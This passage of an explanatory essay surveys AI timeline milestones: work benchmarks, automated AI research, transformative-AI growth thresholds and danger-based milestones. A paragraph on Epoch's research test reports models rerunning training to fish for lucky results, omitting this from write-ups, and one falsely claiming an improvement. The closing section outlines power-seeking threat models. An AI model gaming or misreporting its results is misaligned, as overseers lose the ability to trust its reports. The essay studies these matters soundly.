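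The RLI also provides a real example of how counting tasks and counting money can give different results. In 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but clients had paid only $1,720 for these, or 1.2 percent of the $143,991 they had paid for all the projects. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1 percent against 1.7 percent), but the ones GPT-5 completed were worth more ($1,180 against $858).

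GDPval uses wages to choose occupations but not to calculate the score. Each occupation has the same number of tasks, whatever its total pay. A score of 74 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 74 percent of the work in those occupations, or work worth 74 percent of the $3 trillion.

### Why the scores differ so much

The higher score is the older one, so the dates of the latest scores don't explain the gap. Brand and Burnham suggested that RLI scores were low because the projects take people longer and because models are worse with images, sound and video than with text. The Center for AI Safety has since found that a model's success on the RLI doesn't fall as the human working time rises, so length is probably not the main cause. The type of output is a better explanation. For example, an AI can write a good report but still make an advertisement in which the logo changes between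 shots.

A comparison using a single model supports this. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scores Opus 5.5 at 73.5 percent on tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, more than three times its score on the RLI. The grading also differs, because an AI judge marks the Mercor tasks against a list of required facts. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the RLI, the judge overstated the success of newer models by a factor of two to three. Checking facts against a list is easier than judging a 3D model, so Mercor's scores are probably less inflated than that, but they may still be too high.

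The work in both GDPval and the RLI is tidier than most office work. GDPval leaves out tasks that rely on unwritten know-how, private data, specialized company software or talking to people. Its instructions also include everything the AI needs to know, whereas real employees often have to find out what the task is. Performance fell when the instructions gave less context.

The RLI omits work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management, which probably makes AI look better. But it also omits back-end programming, because judges can't easily inspect it in a web browser. That probably makes AI look worse, since programming is one of its strengths. Brand and Burnham conclude that even if AI got top scores on such tests, people would delegate and check more of their work, but AI wouldn't take over whole jobs.

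Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) designed a newer test, *GDPx*, to cover only part of the economy. They argue that AI will earn most of its early revenue in a few fields where the best models are worth their price, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, so they leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 percent in early November 2026. This selection is reasonable for tracking the strongest models, but the test can't show when AI can do "most" work, because that includes much ordinary work in the excluded industries.

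A forecaster might nevertheless take "most" to mean a score above 50 percent on one of these tests. AI passed that mark on GDPval between October 2025 and February 2026, but had not passed it on the RLI by October 2026. A straight line through the RLI's best scores in October 2025 and October 2026 reaches 50 percent in spring 2028, while a logistic curve through the same two points reaches it in spring 2027. Neither extrapolation is a serious forecast, especially since the harness changed between the two dates.

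## Automation of science and of AI research

Researchers earn a tiny share of all wages, so AI could take over all their work and barely change the measures based on paid work. Yet some forecasters treat research as the most important milestone, because AI that speeds up research could bring every later milestone sooner. Among fields of research, AI research matters most because it produces better AI. Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research.

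A definition of automated research has to specify how much of the work the AI does. It might write the code for experiments, choose which experiments to run, or do everything a research organization does, and these capabilities could arrive years apart.

### PASTA

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky proposed a milestone called PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy at the time, wanted to forecast AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, without getting into arguments about AGI.

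Scientific research can be automated by one system or many. Karnofsky expected companies to build separate AIs for writing papers, criticizing designs and managing other AIs, until some set of them could do all the research work that once needed people. Such a set can be narrower than AGI, because AIs that advance physics and chip design don't have to be good at teaching children.

The definition is less clear about physical work. "All of the human activities" should include handling samples and repairing equipment, but Karnofsky's examples, such as writing instructions for experiments and designing manufacturing processes, are things people do at a computer. If a forecaster includes physical laboratory work, their forecast also depends on progress in robotics.

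Karnofsky chose research because he thinks the supply of human minds limits innovation. New ideas make people more productive, but they don't quickly produce more researchers. PASTA could copy itself, and some of its ideas would be ways to build more and better PASTA systems, which would then have more ideas. Existing AI contributes to research but doesn't start this loop, because people still have to do some of the steps.

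In a later post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky asked what would happen if AI could automate only 99 percent of the work. Suppose research needs all its parts in fixed proportions and people must still do 1 percent of it. If every researcher moves to that 1 percent, research can go at most 100 times as fast. With 90 percent automated, the limit is 10 times as fast, and with 50 percent, twice as fast. Automating 99 percent could therefore greatly accelerate research but would not create a self-sustaining loop, because progress would again depend on the number of people. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also uses a 99 percent threshold, but only for AI research.

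### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and soon becomes superintelligent. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since built a forecasting model with a series of milestones, each covering more work than the last, and has updated its dates several times.

The superhuman coder has the most exact threshold. An AI company must be able to use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. On average, the agents must finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 engineers would need 6,000 such agents, which together could do as much coding as 180,000 copies of its best engineer. The definition covers building experiments, but not devising them or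 choosing which to run.

The team later switched to a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as the full automation of coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition doesn't require a particular speed, number of copies or share of computing power.

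An AI can fit one description of the automated coder without fitting the other. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 2 units of software a week without AI, its AI could produce 3 without engineers, and together they produce 20. If the company had to choose, it would keep the AI, so the AI would meet the criterion. But without the engineers, output would fall from 20 units to 3, so few people would call this full automation. Companies are also unlikely to face this choice, so deciding whether AI has reached the milestone means judging what a company would do if it did.

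A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also needs good research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas and experiments. Lifland and colleagues place this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The human team in this comparison is stronger than the one used for the automated coder, since few companies employ a team like that.

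The next milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), compares AI with top experts across virtually all cognitive tasks, not only AI research. These would include law, medicine and running a business. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and they sometimes label it "AGI" in their charts.

Superintelligence (ASI) has to be much better than the best humans at the same range of tasks. In the model, "much better" means that the AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If the median professional scored 50 on a test and the best human scored 80, a superintelligence would need to score 140. This definition only works on a scale where the size of the gaps between scores is meaningful, and most professions have no such scale.

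### The progress multiplier

The AI research progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research advances with AI's help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes in two weeks the progress that would otherwise take three. Kokotajlo and colleagues assigned a multiplier of 5 to the superhuman coder and 25 to the superhuman AI researcher in the forecasts behind their scenario.

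Suppose that people working without AI would need five years to get from the first of these systems to the second. With a constant multiplier of 5, the work would take one year. But the multiplier rises as the AI improves, and if it climbs from 5 to 25 by the same percentage for each unit of research completed, the work would take about six months. Repeating this calculation for later milestones compresses decades of research into months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) note in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the AI 2027 scenario placed everything from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027.

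The multiplier from faster coding is smaller than the coding speedup itself. If coding takes half of a team's time and becomes 20 times as fast, the team as a whole works only 1.9 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, makes a similar argument about software output. He argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to how much more code a company will produce, however fast coding gets. A multiplier of 5 from coding alone therefore assumes that plentiful code can partly replace other inputs, for example by making experiments smaller and less prone to bugs. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model dated full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the project now expected less acceleration before that point.

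The most important recent estimate of the multiplier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a multiplier of 1.7, which matches 2<sup>0.8</sup>. At that rate, one year of work produces about 20 months of progress at the old pace.

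This estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that extra computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. If so, the true multiplier is lower, because the definition counts only AI's own contribution.

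### One team's dates for several milestones

Members of the AI Futures Project publish separate forecasts, but they use the same model of progress to estimate when AI will reach several milestones. Comparing their dates therefore shows the effect of a milestone's definition more directly than comparing dates from unrelated forecasters.

| Milestone | Forecast | Forecaster and date |
|---|---|---|
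| Superhuman coder | Median 2030 | Lifland, April 2025 |
| Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Kokotajlo, April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Kokotajlo, August 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | All the authors, November 2026 |
| TED-AI | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 | Range across the authors, November 2026 |

The team changed its mind between April and November, which is why the table seems to break the ordering rule by dating the automated coder to 2028 and the more demanding superhuman AI researcher to 2027. To isolate the effect of the definition, we need forecasts that one person made at about the same time.

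In April 2025, Lifland put TED-AI in 2031, one year after his date for the superhuman coder. In spring and summer 2026, Kokotajlo put the superhuman AI researcher about half a year after the automated coder. In November, the team thought that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving by the end of that year. These forecasters put only months or a year between one milestone and a much harder one because they expect each milestone to speed up work on the next. The gap between the two definitions in the survey of AI researchers was 69 years.

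New evidence has moved their dates much further. Lifland's median for TED-AI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, and by November even the most cautious author gave TED-AI a 35 percent chance of arriving before 2028. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the latest change. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a multiplier of 1.7 by November was below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

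Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extrapolating the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the multiplier of 1.7. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) likewise writes that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

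Tadepalli accepts much of the evidence about AI research but disputes the last steps of the argument. METR's study of how much AI speeds up AI research at one company doesn't show how quickly a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would lead to AI that outperforms top experts such as lawyers and surgeons (TED-AI). That could depend on collecting data outside AI research, which may be slow however good the researchers are. If Tadepalli is right, SAR and TED-AI could be many years apart, and a forecast for one would be a poor guide to the other.

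Journalists have often confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that newspapers compared the scenario's year, 2027, with the medians from its later forecasts. The forecasters had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were already later than 2027. Part of the apparent delay therefore came from comparing a most likely year with a median.

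Since August 2026, the team has forecast each milestone's date assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. So a government ban or a long pause by the leading companies would delay the milestone without showing that the forecast was wrong.

### How much the threshold matters

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also published a simple method for forecasting when the automated coder will arrive. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

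The table changes one of his estimates at a time, using other figures that the team discusses.

| Change to the estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | Spring 2030 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the milestone by less than four months, because uplift is growing so fast by then. Uncertainty about how much AI helps engineers today moves the date by more than two years. The team's older method, which extrapolates the length of coding task that AI can complete, is even more sensitive to its assumptions. METR found that changing one assumption about that trend could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

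### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet them. These dates are targets rather than median forecasts, and the goals are defined by job title, with no test for whether they have been met.

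September 2026 has passed, and whether OpenAI met the first goal depends on what an intern has to do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place with an average score of 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of six models, including newer versions of both. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

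Interns don't usually meet that standard either. A model that does two-thirds of what a task requires, and needs someone to find and fix the rest, can fairly be called an intern. The same result would count strongly against calling it an automated researcher, which has to work without that help. OpenAI and its critics could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the company had met its first goal.

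### Coding, discovery and running a research program

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of discovery, which The Free Press Journal described in *"It's Soon"* (2026). Developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Because the theory would not be in its training data, the AI would have to discover it rather than recall it. The test measures the AI against Einstein at his best, so almost every living physicist would fail it.

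The test would also be difficult to run fairly. Any later text that slipped into the training data could reveal the answer. Modern models learn from far more text than exists from before 1911, so an AI might fail because it had too little training data. Einstein had also published some of the central ideas by then, so the test covers only part of the discovery.

Epoch AI ran a smaller experiment on the same principle. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) used a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, were given a strong existing method to beat. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with an idea, program it, test it and decide what to try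 next.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, the figure was 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although the model claimed that it had.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. A research manager using these models would have to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of automation.

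Newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorized the paper and still didn't match its results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

The experiment was a hard test because Owen and Bye compared the models with a published success, which most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched either. It also covered only one method, and companies have since replaced the models it tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant skills are advancing fast and becoming harder to measure. Still, the result shows that these two models could not run a research project unaided, even though AI was already writing most of the code at the leading companies.

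AI has done far better at discovery in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Under a definition based on important discoveries, AI reached the milestone in the month Owen and Bye published their results.

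One likely reason for the difference is that formal proofs are easier to check than new training methods. A computer can verify every step of a proof, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and keep only those that work. Testing a new training method requires slow, expensive experiments with noisy results, and in Epoch's test the models exploited the noise. A superhuman AI researcher would have to choose which experiments are worth the computing time and report failures honestly.

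## Transformative AI and thresholds of economic growth

Transformative AI (TAI) is the best-known milestone defined by AI's effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI with only a few abilities can meet a milestone of this kind if its consequences are large enough. Proving a famous conjecture would not be enough if it left most people's lives unchanged.

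Karnofsky was helping Open Philanthropy decide what to fund, and he judged a cause by how many people it affects and how deeply. He therefore asked what the most significant developments in history had been and whether AI could match them. Whether a machine is conscious or has the full range of human abilities doesn't settle that question. An AI that only did research, like PASTA, would be transformative if it sped up technological progress enough, even if it wasn't AGI.

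Because this definition leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. An AI is transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at a cost similar to employing people.
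- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

The condition about jobs concerns what AI can do, and its fixed year keeps the list of tasks from changing. Someone could check it as soon as the AI exists, while the other two conditions depend on a historical judgment that might take decades. Karnofsky accepts that neither the rough nor the detailed definition strictly implies the other. For example, an AI might be able to do most jobs while laws keep it out of workplaces, so no great transition follows. His forecast of at least a 10 percent chance of TAI by 2036 uses the detailed definition.

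### Degrees of transformation

People also call electricity and the internet transformative, but neither changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) identify practical irreversibility as the common feature of such changes, meaning that no group could undo them, however motivated. Smaller changes can also be irreversible. They mention the QWERTY keyboard, which has persisted since the 1870s although better layouts may exist. They therefore grade AI by how broad and extreme its effects could be.

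| Level | Potential effect | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Irreversible change, mainly in one area of society | Nuclear weapons in warfare |
| Transformative AI | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same, and extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

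Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs at the radical level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for the level below, so a forecast that uses their definition should give an earlier date. They thought existing AI might already be narrowly transformative if governments and armies used it widely enough, for example in surveillance or drone swarms.

### Size, speed and visibility

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution doesn't specify how big the change has to be. Open Philanthropy found that most people who read its definition pictured something too small, such as the "fourth industrial revolution" that business writers discuss, so it published a chart of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The chart shows a much larger change after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars,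 but it doesn't give a threshold for transformative AI.

The speed of the transition is just as unclear. Britain's Industrial Revolution lasted from the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, and an AI-driven transition of the same size could take a decade or a century. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year, about the world's average since 1900, becomes 19 times as large in a century without transformative AI. At 30 percent a year, it would grow by the same amount in just over 11 years. A forecaster who considers only the size of the change can't distinguish between these two cases.

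AI might count as transformative before its effects are visible. Open Philanthropy explains in a footnote that AI developments need only "lock in" the eventual impact, and suggests that by 1810 the Industrial Revolution may have been bound to transform the world, although most of its effects were still to come. On this reading, TAI could arrive decades before it shows up in economic statistics, and nobody could be sure at the time that it had arrived. A forecaster who requires visible effects would give a much later date for the same course of events.

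### Growth rates as thresholds

Some forecasters define transformative AI (TAI) more exactly by the growth rate of world output, which combines the size and speed of the change in one number. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used TAI to mean AI that drives world output to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes her threshold and calls growth above 30 percent "explosive". METR's overview of AGI definitions includes a lower threshold of 10 percent, from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

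A tenfold increase in growth has some historical precedent. In the estimates that Davidson uses, yearly growth first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30 percent. The oldest figures are very uncertain, though, and Davidson doesn't treat the pattern as a law.

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in

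ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

At 3 percent annual growth, an economy doubles in about 23 years (0.693 ÷ 0.0296). At 30 percent, it doubles in about 2.6 years (0.693 ÷ 0.262). At Nadella's 10 percent, it doubles in 7.3 years.

The threshold also has to specify what causes the growth and how long it lasts. If a war or pandemic cut world output by a quarter and output recovered the next year, that year's growth would be 33 percent with no contribution from AI. Cotra has also used a conditional definition, which counts software as transformative if it would speed up growth tenfold once people used it everywhere it was profitable. This definition dates the milestone by what AI can do, even if firms take years to adopt it.

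Growth can also measure how suddenly AI changes the economy. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a "slow takeoff", partly because he expected someone to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone built AGI itself. AI Impacts records his test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The four-year doubling requires average growth of 19 percent a year, and the one-year doubling requires 100 percent. The test specifies the order and spacing of the two doublings but doesn't give a date for either.

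An economy can fail this test even if AI improves steadily. A reply to *A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast* considers a world in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is simply human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year:

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
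| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

The first one-year doubling of output comes between years 4 and 5. Output had almost doubled over the previous four years, and a little growth in human output would complete that doubling, so the takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output instead grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was 12.5. Total output would have risen by about an eighth in the four years before, so the takeoff would count as fast.

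### The argument for explosive growth

Growth of 30 percent seems implausible next to the last 150 years, in which income per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2 percent a year. Davidson starts his argument from the past 10,000 years, over which the growth of total world output sped up a great deal. He thinks a feedback loop explains much of this acceleration. New ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more new ideas.

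The loop can accelerate because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If the world doubles its workers and factories, it can make twice as much with existing technology. If the technology also becomes twice as productive, the world makes four times as much. But around 1880, people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. More output no longer led to more people, which would explain why growth stopped accelerating.

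AI that could do any worker's job would restart the loop, because people could use extra output to build more AI workers, which would produce more ideas and more output. Davidson finds that standard models of modern growth also tend to predict explosive growth if machines can replace people well enough. In one of the main models, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and growth stays high only if automation keeps spreading or becomes complete.

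Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time to cause explosive growth this century at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then do so at more than one third. Multiplying them gives his overall estimate of more than 10 percent. If these minimums were his actual estimates, a milestone defined by AI's ability to replace workers would be three times as likely this century as one defined by 30 percent growth.

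He also saw the lack of any sign of acceleration in economic statistics as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about 20 years. Using a similar growth threshold, Cotra estimated about a 50 percent chance of TAI by 2050.

### Bottlenecks

Many economists expect much slower growth because people will still have to do some tasks, and those tasks will limit output just as they limit the speed of partly automated research. If a building crew spends 30 hours on each renovation, 10 of them on paperwork, even instant paperwork lets it complete only 50 percent more renovations.

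Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. If AI could do some set of tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))<sup>σ ÷ (1 − σ)</sup>

where *s* is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks. The Greek letter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra output of the automated tasks is useless without more of the rest. As σ approaches 1, the gain becomes infinite.

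| What AI does without limit | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive labor | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. About two thirds of US GDP goes to workers, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. On these figures, even unlimited cognitive labor would raise GDP by only 19 percent (they report 18). Spread over ten years, that adds less than two percentage points to yearly growth. But an AI that does work earning half of all wages is roughly at the cutoff in Karnofsky's condition about jobs. The same AI could therefore count as transformative by his detailed definition and still fall far short of the growth threshold.

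The 19 percent is probably too low, because the calculation holds output of the remaining human tasks fixed, as if the displaced workers did nothing. If they moved to those tasks and doubled the output, the same formula would give a one-time gain of about 48 percent, which is still far from explosive growth.

Some historical evidence supports the argument about bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarizes an article by Jones, who points out that US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. However, none of these technologies could do nearly all human work, so they're weak evidence about one that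 could.

Davidson replies that people may eventually automate every essential task or reorganize work so that the remaining ones no longer matter. The rewards for removing a bottleneck would be enormous, and only one country would need to do it. China's economy grew by almost 10 percent a year for four decades, so 30 percent would be about three times a rate that a large economy has already sustained. Some tasks, such as caring for people, may remain because customers want a person to do them. Davidson thought it less than 50 percent likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth, but he had spent very little time on the question.

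Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes if machines take over every task, but dispute how soon that could happen. In their model, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model stops applying at some point.

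Both results depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". From its answers, they calculated that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks they do. When they halved the rate of automation that ChatGPT estimated, that minimum fell to 0.1 points.

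*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than Jones is willing to imagine. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the divide between economists and AI companies largely to their views on bottlenecks. People who agree on when AI will outperform office workers can therefore still give very different dates for TAI.

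### What GDP misses

GDP is also a poor measure of some of the changes that matter most. Suppose households spend half their money on things that AI makes ten times cheaper, while other prices stay the same. A basket of goods that cost $100 now costs $55. If AI makes those things 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket costs about $50. The AI in the second case is a thousand times more productive, but real income is only about 10 percent higher than in the first.

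GDP also leaves out gains in health and lifespan, because it counts spending on medicine but not the extra years people live. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-assisted medical research could give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that this might matter more than any gain in output. Most people would probably call this transformative even if growth stayed at 3 percent.

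AI could also change who holds power without making the world much richer. A surveillance system or an autonomous weapon could meet Karnofsky's detailed definition if it changed the world enough, much as nuclear weapons transformed international relations without causing explosive growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links may even bring the dangers forward while delaying the benefits, because large economic gains require AI to do nearly everything, whereas breaking one essential link can cause great harm. For example, an AI that excels only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A forecaster who looks only for 30 percent growth would not detect this kind of change until after the damage had occurred.

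### Forecasts of growth after AGI

Metaculus forecasts of growth after AGI are the clearest evidence that AGI and explosive growth are different milestones. In October 2026, the median forecast was that world output would be growing by 7.41 percent a year five years after AGI, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 3.38 to 11.6 percent. At the median rate, output would double in a little under ten years, which is more than twice as fast as now but far below Cotra's 20 to 30 percent. Only 35 people answered, so these figures are rough.

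On Metaculus, 28 forecasters put the share of the US population with jobs five years after AGI at 39.7 percent, compared with about 60 percent of adults in recent years. Such a fall would transform many people's lives even if economic growth did not pass any threshold.

Economists expect even less growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 working paper, reports a survey about the US economy conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), it covered 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above the 1.7 to 2.0 percent in typical official and private forecasts.

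Survey respondents also considered a rapid-progress scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives their median growth forecasts.

| Group | Growth by 2030 | Growth by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |

Even at the 5.3 percent annual growth the AI experts forecast, output would take more than 13 years to double. The typical economist expects AI that outperforms people at most tasks to bring slower growth than the postwar boom of the 1950s and 1960s, which averaged about 4 percent a year.

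Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. AI that capable would probably meet Karnofsky's condition about jobs if it was also cheap enough. If so, the median economist sees a substantial chance of transformative AI by 2030 when it is defined by ability, but expects growth far below 30 percent even two decades later.

The survey ended before most of 2026's advances in AI, which may have made the rapid scenario more likely, but those advances don't necessarily change how much growth economists would expect in that scenario. The working paper found that experts disagreed more because of their beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI than because of their beliefs about how quickly it would arrive. Better AI may therefore do little to bring their growth forecasts closer together until its effects appear in the economy.

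## Milestones defined by danger

Many people who follow timeline forecasts want to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe and need to know how much time they have. They can't infer this directly from a date for AGI or for faster economic growth. An AI that excels only at hacking or designing pathogens could be extremely dangerous long before any AI can do most jobs, while an AGI that only answers questions under close supervision might be fairly safe for years.

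Superintelligence may also come too late to be a useful milestone for this purpose. Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs no more capable than people would still be a threat, because they could outnumber humans, control more resources and coordinate against them. Some authors therefore define milestones by what AI would need in order to do enormous harm.

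### Advanced, planning, strategically aware systems

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, examined the argument that AI systems with the wrong objectives might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Unlike a nuclear plant that melts down, such a system might try to stop people from cleaning up the damage, because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith focused on what he called APS systems, which are advanced, able to plan and strategically aware.

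"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" by Joe Carlsmith defines an AI as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can qualify, as long as they almost fully automate the tasks.

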